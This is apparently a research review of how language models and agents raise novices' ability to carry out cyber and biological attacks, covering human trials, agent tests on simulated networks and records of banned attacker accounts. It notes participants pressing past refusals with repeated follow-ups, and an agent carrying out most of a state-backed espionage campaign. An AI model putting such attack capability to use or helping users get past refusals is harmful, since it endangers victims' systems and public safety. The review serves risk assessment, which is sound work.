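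The speed figures are also limited because they include only people who finished. For example, a quick novice might take four hours unaided, while a slow one would never finish. With AI, the quick one might take two hours and the slow one seven. The average time among those who finished would then rise from four hours to four and a half, even though AI helped both. The real speedup could therefore be larger than 2.2 times. It could also be smaller, since so few people finished that one or two unusually fast ones would shift the average.

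Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. RAND's summary reports no significance test for this pattern. The smaller trial by Che and colleagues had a somewhat similar result, in that novices with code from a model got further on average. However, hardly anyone reached the later questions, so the pattern may instead reflect how little opportunity AI had to make a visible difference there. A trial that started some participants halfway along the chain could distinguish between the two explanations.

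If the onboarding explanation is right, AI's main effect in 2025 was to keep beginners from giving up. Few of them would have completed a difficult attack, but more would have made a serious attempt. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer, and to keep fixing known vulnerabilities.

Refusals also reduced the help participants received. About 16 people, a fifth of those with AI, needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on. Someone using a model without safeguards would have wasted less time, but the results don't show how many more people would have finished.

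### Large gains on written biology tasks

The largest reported gains come from tasks on which people only had to produce a correct answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, who had no scientific background, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between having access to language models and having only the internet, so practice could not consistently favour one condition as it did in Meta's study. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task in one condition. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

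Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 1 to 4.6, or 18% accuracy. The effect is still large, and the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

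On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts who had the internet but no models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Scores were low partly because several of the tests, including this one, require people to select every correct statement from a list and count a near miss as a failure.

Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On a test of laboratory knowledge, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices had no equipment to operate and only had to get the right answer out of the model, recognise it and write it down, but they still scored well below the models. The clearest exception was a general exam on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few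 participants had found some of that exam's questions online, so this result may be weak evidence.

Participants were also overconfident in their answers. When they reported being 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35% of the time. Having a model improved people's judgement a little, but still left them with many wrong answers that they felt no need to check.

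The models gave no advantage on a long virology design task in which every participant received the key research paper. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model could have helped people search for the paper, but providing it made that unnecessary. This supports the view that much of a chatbot's value comes from selecting public information. However, the task is weak evidence on its own because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and models refused some requests.

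A chatbot does not always improve written work either. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers from Amazon and a consultancy had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in a controlled exercise. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with it in a second session. Only the gain in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model.

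The specialists also rated the quality of instruction in the plans written with the model, and judged 19% to 69% of them to be at expert level or better, depending on the type of weapon. So in three of the four areas, the model could give expert-level instruction without making people's plans materially better than an internet search did. The comparison between sessions has the same weakness as Meta's study, because most people would improve a plan by returning to it, with or without a model. Requiring a gain in both comparisons partly protects against this.

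### Smaller gains in the laboratory

A nonprofit called Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that its 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

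The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who had language models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

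The models may have helped people grow cells, the easiest of these tasks. In the group with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% and 63%) and statistically significant. The researchers tested several tasks, though, so one significant result could be luck. People with models also grew cells about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. RAND's trial also found its largest gain on the easiest chain.

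The results for partial progress were more favourable to the models. The researchers split the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models got that far. Someone who gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead, so these 21 results are not independent. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 85%. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better treated as a suggestion than as a test.

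Many experts had expected much more. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with a record of accurate predictions (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would finish all three tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% without models and 40% with them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although 17 virologists is a small sample.

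An earlier and much smaller trial suggested a greater benefit from using a model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, as did one of the five without it. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, chance would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are not those of people working alone.

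AISI has reported more worrying findings. It has tested more than 30 advanced systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of that work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. The first finding is about writing a protocol, so it is closer to the gains on written tasks than to Active Site's results. The second is about laboratory work, but it shows uplift only if fewer novices would have succeeded without the model.

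### Where the help was lost

These results suggest that the benefit shrinks on the way from a written answer to finished work.

| What people had to produce | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on written and coding tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Healthy cells over three generations (Active Site) | 55% | 69% |
| All three main laboratory tasks (Active Site) | 7% | 5% |

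The two trials involved different people and tasks, so the table can't show how much of the benefit disappeared for any one person. It also mixes easy and hard work. Still, the trials used models from the same period, and people with models clearly outperformed those without in one trial but barely did in the other.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. An early version of the trial at Los Alamos used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants found the video and audio distracting and mostly went back to reading text.

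But tacit knowledge can't explain everything. Experts had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without access to a model succeeded. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

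Wrong advice is the other main explanation. In the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A novice who doesn't know which materials belong together can't spot a bad list, and may not discover the mistake until the experiment fails days later.

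The cyber trials support this second explanation. Typing a command takes no dexterity, and a person can copy it exactly from the chat. If a lack of manual skill were the main obstacle, RAND's participants should have done far better than Active Site's. Instead, almost all of RAND's participants failed the harder chains, which agents built on newer models later solved. The difficulty in the RAND trial must therefore have been in the exchange between person and model. The advice may have been wrong, or people may have described the situation badly, asked the wrong questions or given up. RAND hasn't published how often each happened.

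Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. These patterns suggest that many participants never learned to use a model effectively. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better alone is consistent with this.

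Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the chance of a large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. On that view, a fivefold increase in the share of people who finish the tasks would roughly double the risk, because an attacker would face other obstacles.

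### Motivation, deadlines, refusals and older models

Trial volunteers and attackers have different reasons to persist. Active Site paid its participants by the hour and barred them from studying the tasks at home, whereas an attacker could study for as long as they liked. This may have lowered the success rate in both groups. Payment could also hide one of the benefits that RAND suspected. If a chatbot helps mainly by stopping beginners from giving up, it will make little difference among people who are paid to keep attending, even though unpaid beginners without a chatbot might quit early.

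A trial's deadline also affects how much uplift it measures. Suppose a chatbot cuts the time that a task takes from ten hours to six. With a one-hour limit, like Meta's, nobody would finish, so there would be no measured uplift. With an eight-hour limit, like RAND's, everyone with the chatbot would finish and nobody else would, so the uplift would be 100 percentage points. With a twelve-hour limit, everyone would finish and the uplift would disappear again, although the chatbot is equally helpful in all three cases. A trial's result therefore applies to attackers with about as much time as its participants had, and a patient attacker may have months. All three trials reduced this problem by recording progress and time as well as success.

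Refusals probably explain some of RAND's result but little of Active Site's, because the laboratory trial used models with their safety filters turned off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, while half of RAND's participants with AI met refusals. This may be partly because exam-style biology questions look more innocent than requests for help breaking into a computer. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study may also have had trouble without mentioning it.

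The most serious limitation is probably the age of the models. The chatbots in these trials date from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial notes in a post for METR (2026) that four new leading models came out during the trial. How much this matters depends on why people failed. Better models can reduce failures caused by wrong advice, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. A person who can't tell whether cells are healthy, or who asks the wrong question, would benefit less.

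After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of people with models would finish all three tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The same forecasters had greatly overestimated the first result, so they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues also note that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

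Repeating the trial would be a better guide than a forecast, and METR's author recommends doing so about every six months. But the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so trials with people will usually test models that developers have already replaced.

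## How much changes when the model can run its own commands?

Nearly everyone in RAND's trial failed the harder attack chains, but agents later completed each of those chains in under an hour. The risk from text-only use depends partly on how much of that difference came from letting the model run its own commands.

### From a line of text to an action

An agent's model still only writes text, and the text can be very simple. Google's security researchers built Naptime to test whether language models can find flaws in programs. In a run logged by Glazunov and Brand (2024), the model starts by writing a single line that names a code-viewing tool and the function it needs. A separate program reads the line, looks up the function and adds its code to the conversation. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for staging attacks on practice networks. The model writes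 a short program between two markers in its reply, and the system extracts the program and runs it.

An agent's commands are text that a person could also read as advice, so turning a text-only model into an agent takes extra software but no retraining. This works better with some models than others. Glazunov and Brand left out the Mistral models because they couldn't get them to work reliably over several steps, and Singer and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Llama 3 models didn't follow instructions well enough to run commands correctly.

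### What execution adds

An agent saves a lot of time. One that runs a command every ten seconds would run 360 in an hour. A person who takes two minutes to copy each command, wait for the result and paste it back would need 12 hours to do the same.

The feedback is also more accurate. In the missing printer example, an agent on the owner's laptop could have checked the network itself instead of relying on the owner's misleading report. An agent can also detect failed steps, which made a large difference in the earlier five-step example, but only if a program can check for the failure. Naptime, for instance, runs the target program and checks whether it crashed.

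Automatic checking makes many attempts worthwhile because nobody has to read the failures. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, and they saw no sign of a limit. An attacker with more money can therefore buy more progress from the same model, but each gain of the same size costs more than the last.

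Exact records help less than one might expect. In one of Singer and colleagues' tests, an agent ran 108 commands and produced a record of almost 158,000 characters. One result, mostly a list of file paths, took up more than 30,000 of them. A person would probably have summarised that result and might have left out something important, but the researchers think such long records made the model lose track of its plan. Incalmo instead stores the information it gathers in a database, from which the model retrieves the facts it needs.

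Agents can stop too early, even though they don't get tired or bored. One agent in the same tests found the web servers it was looking for, tried three unrelated exploits and gave up. PentestGPT never recommended more than six commands on these networks before giving up, even though a researcher was there to type in any it recommended.

### Who controls the connection

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can read requests, refuse them or close an account. But the commands often run on the user's machine, through a program the user chose. Even if the provider doesn't offer a tool feature, it still has to send the model's text to the user, whose program can find commands in that text and run them.

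The provider's other controls work whether or not the model has tools. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o-series models or GPT-5 because a safeguard in OpenAI's public service stopped them from carrying out attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its newer Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a determined attacker can try more than once.

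With a downloadable model, users control both the model and the tools, and the developer can't take the model back. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found in 2026 that two such models were four to five months behind hosted models on 70 security tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap was wider on simulated networks. AISI warned that the result can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC nevertheless expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

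### RAND's follow-up

In their follow-up, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge for under $20 in total, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

Several things changed between the two studies:

| | Human trial | Agent follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
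| Who ran the commands | The participant | Claude Code |
| The human's job | Ask, judge, type and report back | Set the task and deal with stuck processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour each |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |

Newer models could explain part of the difference. Help Net Security reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to the 4.7 months mentioned earlier. Between August 2025 and April 2026, that length would have doubled at the slower rate and slightly more than tripled at the faster one. An increase of that size could let models solve a challenge that had been slightly too hard. But AISI tested models working alone, so its figures don't measure how much better the newer ones had become at advising people.

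No novices took part in the follow-up either. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That's plausible given how little the researchers contributed, but people who designed a challenge may recognise a stuck process sooner than a beginner would. In one run, a model built on progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. That run is weaker evidence of what the second model could have done from the start, but it suggests that partial progress on a break-in gives the next attacker an advantage.

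The security company Forescout made a similar comparison, which has the same problem because the models and the tools changed together. It first tested whether chatbots could help someone with limited experience find and exploit flaws, then repeated the test a year later with agents that could run commands. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that some public models could by then find and exploit flaws without elaborate instructions, though only a few handled the harder tasks well.

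### An experiment that could separate the causes

RAND's studies cover the 2025 models as chatbots and newer models as agents, but not the reverse. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would be cheap, if their providers still offer them. Giving people Opus 4.6 in a chat window would require another trial, but it would show how much the advice itself has improved.

To measure the effect of tools, researchers could take one model and randomly assign novices and experts to use it either as a chatbot or as an agent. Everyone would get the same challenges and the same time limit. Suppose the results were these invented ones:

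| | Chatbot | Agent | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| Experts | 65% | 75% | 10 points |

The model would then know enough to solve most of the challenges, and the novices would have failed to use much of that knowledge when asking questions, typing commands and judging results. If novices with the agent had reached only 20%, the model's own limits would be the more likely obstacle.

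Such a trial is feasible if the effect is large. By the earlier sample-size formula, extended to four groups, it would need about 50 people per group to detect that novices gained 35 points more than experts. If the difference were only 10 points, it would need around 600 per group.

Two additional tests would make the results easier to interpret. The first would run the agent with no person involved, because novices may interrupt an agent that is doing well. The second would require a group of people to copy the chatbot's commands exactly and paste back the full results. If this group did as well as the agent, that would suggest that relaying commands only slows people down, and that the ordinary chatbot users failed because of their own decisions. Deng and colleagues imposed a similar rule in 2023, but on professionals and without a matching agent for comparison.

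### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

Glazunov and Brand compared the same models with and without tools, with no human users in either case. They used Meta's CyberSecEval 2, in which a model reads a small flawed program and must supply an input that makes the program misbehave. In the original test, the model gives one answer and can't write out any reasoning. With the Naptime tools, it can take up to 16 steps to look through the code, run calculations and watch how the program responds to different inputs.

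The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model solved every task. The memory corruption scores come from a corrected version of the test, because the original had an unintended easy solution.

| Test and model | One attempt, answer only | One attempt, Naptime | Best of 20, answer only | Best of 20, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
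| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The two stronger models did far better on buffer overflows with tools, while GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to use several tools in a row without a mistake. On memory corruption, tools made little difference when the model had one attempt and helped mainly when it had 20.

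Google's reported improvement of up to 20 times compares GPT-4 Turbo's published score of 0.05 for one answer with its perfect score over repeated Naptime runs. When both setups get 20 attempts, the improvement is fivefold. Even that overstates what tools add, because the original test also banned written reasoning. Someone using a chatbot would let it reason, and Heelan's experiment showed that a model can find a subtle flaw by reasoning without any tools. A fairer comparison would have included a third version of the test, with reasoning but no tools.

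Some of the gain carried over to real software. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts how Naptime's successor, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in the widely used database SQLite in 2024. The same model had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows when it could give only one answer, without tools.

Incalmo tests something slightly different, because both setups in its main comparison could run commands. Singer and colleagues built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one of the attacker's goals on 3 of them with an ordinary command line and on 37 with Incalmo. This standard was lenient, since one success in five attempts was enough. With Incalmo, the model succeeded all five times on 28 of the networks, but it reached every goal on only 9.

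With Incalmo, a translation layer, the model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs work out and run the commands. Without this layer, 47% to 90% of the agents' commands were irrelevant, depending on the model and network, and many of the relevant ones were wrong. When the researchers replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrow ones, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. Having a language model do the work of all five conventional programs also failed on all three networks where they tried it.

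The study also tested text-only advice on ten of the networks. A researcher typed in whatever PentestGPT recommended, with GPT-4o as its model, and reached no goals. GPT-4o did no better as an agent with an ordinary command line, but with Incalmo it succeeded on at least six of the ten. At least for that model, running commands was not enough without software that carried out its decisions correctly.

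This is promising for an expert with a chatbot. If the model can choose the right broad step, the expert could do the translation layer's job by hand. However, an expert also needs the model's suggestions least. A novice needs the commands as well, and these models made many of their mistakes in the commands.

The practice networks had no active defenders and contained only known vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also says that some of Incalmo's tools suited the test scenarios and that real networks would need new ones.

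### What agents could do by December 2026

The translation layer may matter less with newer models. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the International AI Safety Report judged in early 2026 that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". But in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

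AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the section where a fictional company keeps its research, starting without login details and with no instructions beyond the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

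| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 73%. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

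The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but nobody watching for intruders. Help Net Security notes that one Windows feature for protecting passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as an unintended "position of assumed compromise". But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

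Human defenders might have made a large difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that the model solved all the small challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. But it succeeded on only 52% of those about avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

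The NCSC is similarly careful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol could also run commands, but it failed every time. A better model can therefore take an agent from no successes to all of them. In Singer and colleagues' study, better software took the same model from 3 networks to 37. The effect of a better model or better software could each be large enough to explain why the RAND challenges went from nearly impossible to easy.

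AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so its result provides little direct evidence about text-only use. But it makes older assumptions about human guidance less safe. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, a study with Irregular, tested three 2025 models on ten web-hacking challenges and found that they did well on directed tasks but worse with less direction. SC Media reports that the study found combining human direction with AI execution worked best, but a year later the Astra models needed only a goal.

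### Does withholding tools reduce the danger?

From these results, I think it's mostly true that the text-only models tested so far pose little risk when a novice attempts a long attack, because execution matters most. That argument is weaker for tasks that end in text, such as writing a phishing message. It also doesn't fit all work on code, since GPT 5.4 found slightly more flaws in the *RustMizan* test by reading than with tools.

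The argument also relies on tests that leave out the most relevant person, a skilled attacker who can use a model's good advice and ignore the bad. Naptime's baseline had no human user, and the operator of PentestGPT in the Incalmo study only typed in commands. Neither test measured what such an attacker would achieve with a current model.

The argument that withholding tools protects almost nobody, because anyone can add them, is convincing for downloadable models. It was weaker in 2025, because adding a command line got Sonnet 4 into only 3 of 40 networks, and Incalmo took about 8,000 lines of code to write. But Singer and colleagues have published that code, so others don't have to write it. By April 2026, RAND needed only Claude Code, which anyone could install.

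Leaving tools out of a hosted model makes misuse slower and less convenient, and some people will give up. Refusals and monitoring give the provider more protection, because they also apply when users connect their own tools. The lack of tools is also only a small obstacle for someone who can get an agent elsewhere. Sperisen and colleagues point out that installing Claude Code may still be daunting for people without technical skills, but that a chatbot can help them do it.

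## What do records of real attackers show?

Trials use volunteers and practice systems, so they can't show what criminals do with a model. AI companies' files on banned accounts, posts on criminals' forums and logs that attackers leave behind show this more directly. But none of these sources has a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how attackers use models than of how much the models help.

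### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The analysis leaves out other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to match their activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, so it probably excludes people who asked only a couple of vague questions.

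Most of these people wanted help with preparation, and writing malicious software was the most common task.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Hiding files or code from detection | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or avoiding security tools | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to another in a network | 6.5% |

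A text-only model can do much of the preparatory work, because malware is code and the attacker can run it later. Moving through a network depends far more on what each machine sends back. The low figure of 6.5% (54 accounts) might mean that attackers found Claude less useful at that stage, or that few of them got that far. Many seem to have had access to a machine or expected to get it, since 56% wanted help collecting data.

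The pattern changed only slightly over the year. In the second half, malware development became less common and looking up accounts on a victim's system became more common. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues think this reflects more attackers using Claude inside networks, but say better detection may have contributed.

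### What the risk score measures

Anthropic's score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker, including how clear their intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. The riskiest interfaces on this scale are agentic coding tools, such as Claude Code, and the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The last 30 points are for actual or potential impact.

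A high score therefore means that Anthropic judged an account dangerous, not that anyone was harmed. It also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody estimated what the same attacker would have done without Claude.

Guru and colleagues found that people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This result is hard to interpret because the risk score gives agent users extra points, but at face value it is strong evidence against the view that text-only use is safer.

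Suppose users get 10 points for using an agent and 4 for using a chat window. If both groups average 47 points in total, the chat users averaged 43 on everything else and the agent users 37. Leaving the interface aside, the chat users would look more dangerous.

That could easily result from how accounts were selected for the analysis. An agent leaves a long trail of commands, which makes its user's techniques easy to identify. A chat user may have to ask for something blatant before anyone notices and can describe the activity in detail. Similarly, a restaurant that has survived for years on a back street probably serves better food than one beside the station, because it needed good food to stay open, not because the location improved its cooking.

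Another possibility is that the interface is worth so few points that it barely affects the total. The analysts handled a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score before comparing the two. They found only a weak correlation of 0.28, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. They describe no such correction for the interface.

The number of chat-only accounts also affects how small a gap the comparison could detect. Since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, at most about 166 could have used only chat, and the actual number is lower because some of those 166 used the API. If 80 accounts used only chat, 600 used only agentic tools and scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points. The comparison could then miss a small gap but probably not a large one. For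 scale, accounts that used Claude to move through networks scored 10.5 points higher on average than those that didn't.

The interface points also make the rise in risk over the year harder to interpret. If more attackers switched to Claude Code in the second half, scores would have risen even if their requests had stayed the same.

The finding suggests that the chat-only accounts in the analysis weren't trivial cases, but it gives no reason to think that a typical attacker would be as dangerous with a chatbot as with an agent.

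### GTG-1002

The highest-risk attacker in Anthropic's records stood out for what its agents did. Anthropic disclosed the operation, labelled GTG-1002, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

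GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques. The median for the banned accounts was 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to how the group connected Claude Code to security tools and let it act. Claude chose what to examine next, collected login details, moved through victims' systems and prepared data for download. People set the overall direction and controlled the final download.

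The group received the maximum score of 100. A chat-only user can't reach that total because the chat interface earns fewer points. The score therefore partly reflects the analysts' prior view that agents are riskier, so the description of what Claude did is better evidence than the score.

A state-backed group could presumably have carried out many of the same steps from written advice, but it would have needed more people or more time to attack 30 organisations. Some of Anthropic's critics doubt that the agent gave the group much of an advantage. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate, and notes that the attackers mostly automated common open-source tools. But failures matter less to an attacker who can try many targets with little effort.

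Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. It reports that in most of the cyber operations it describes, the AI executed or coordinated the attack rather than only answering questions as a chatbot. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical. They are good evidence of what some serious attackers do, but they can't show how common it is for people who misuse Claude to use agents.

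### What criminals wrote on forums

Posts on underground forums give a very different impression. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched a large archive for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

Two researchers examined 3,203 of these closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to select the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant. The model also labeled threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but these labels were almost always wrong, so the researchers didn't use them. The study therefore doesn't count how many beginners AI helped.

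Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had turned beginners into capable attackers. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets before. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability. Supposedly unrestricted criminal chatbots attracted a lot of interest, but reviewers mostly found them disappointing.

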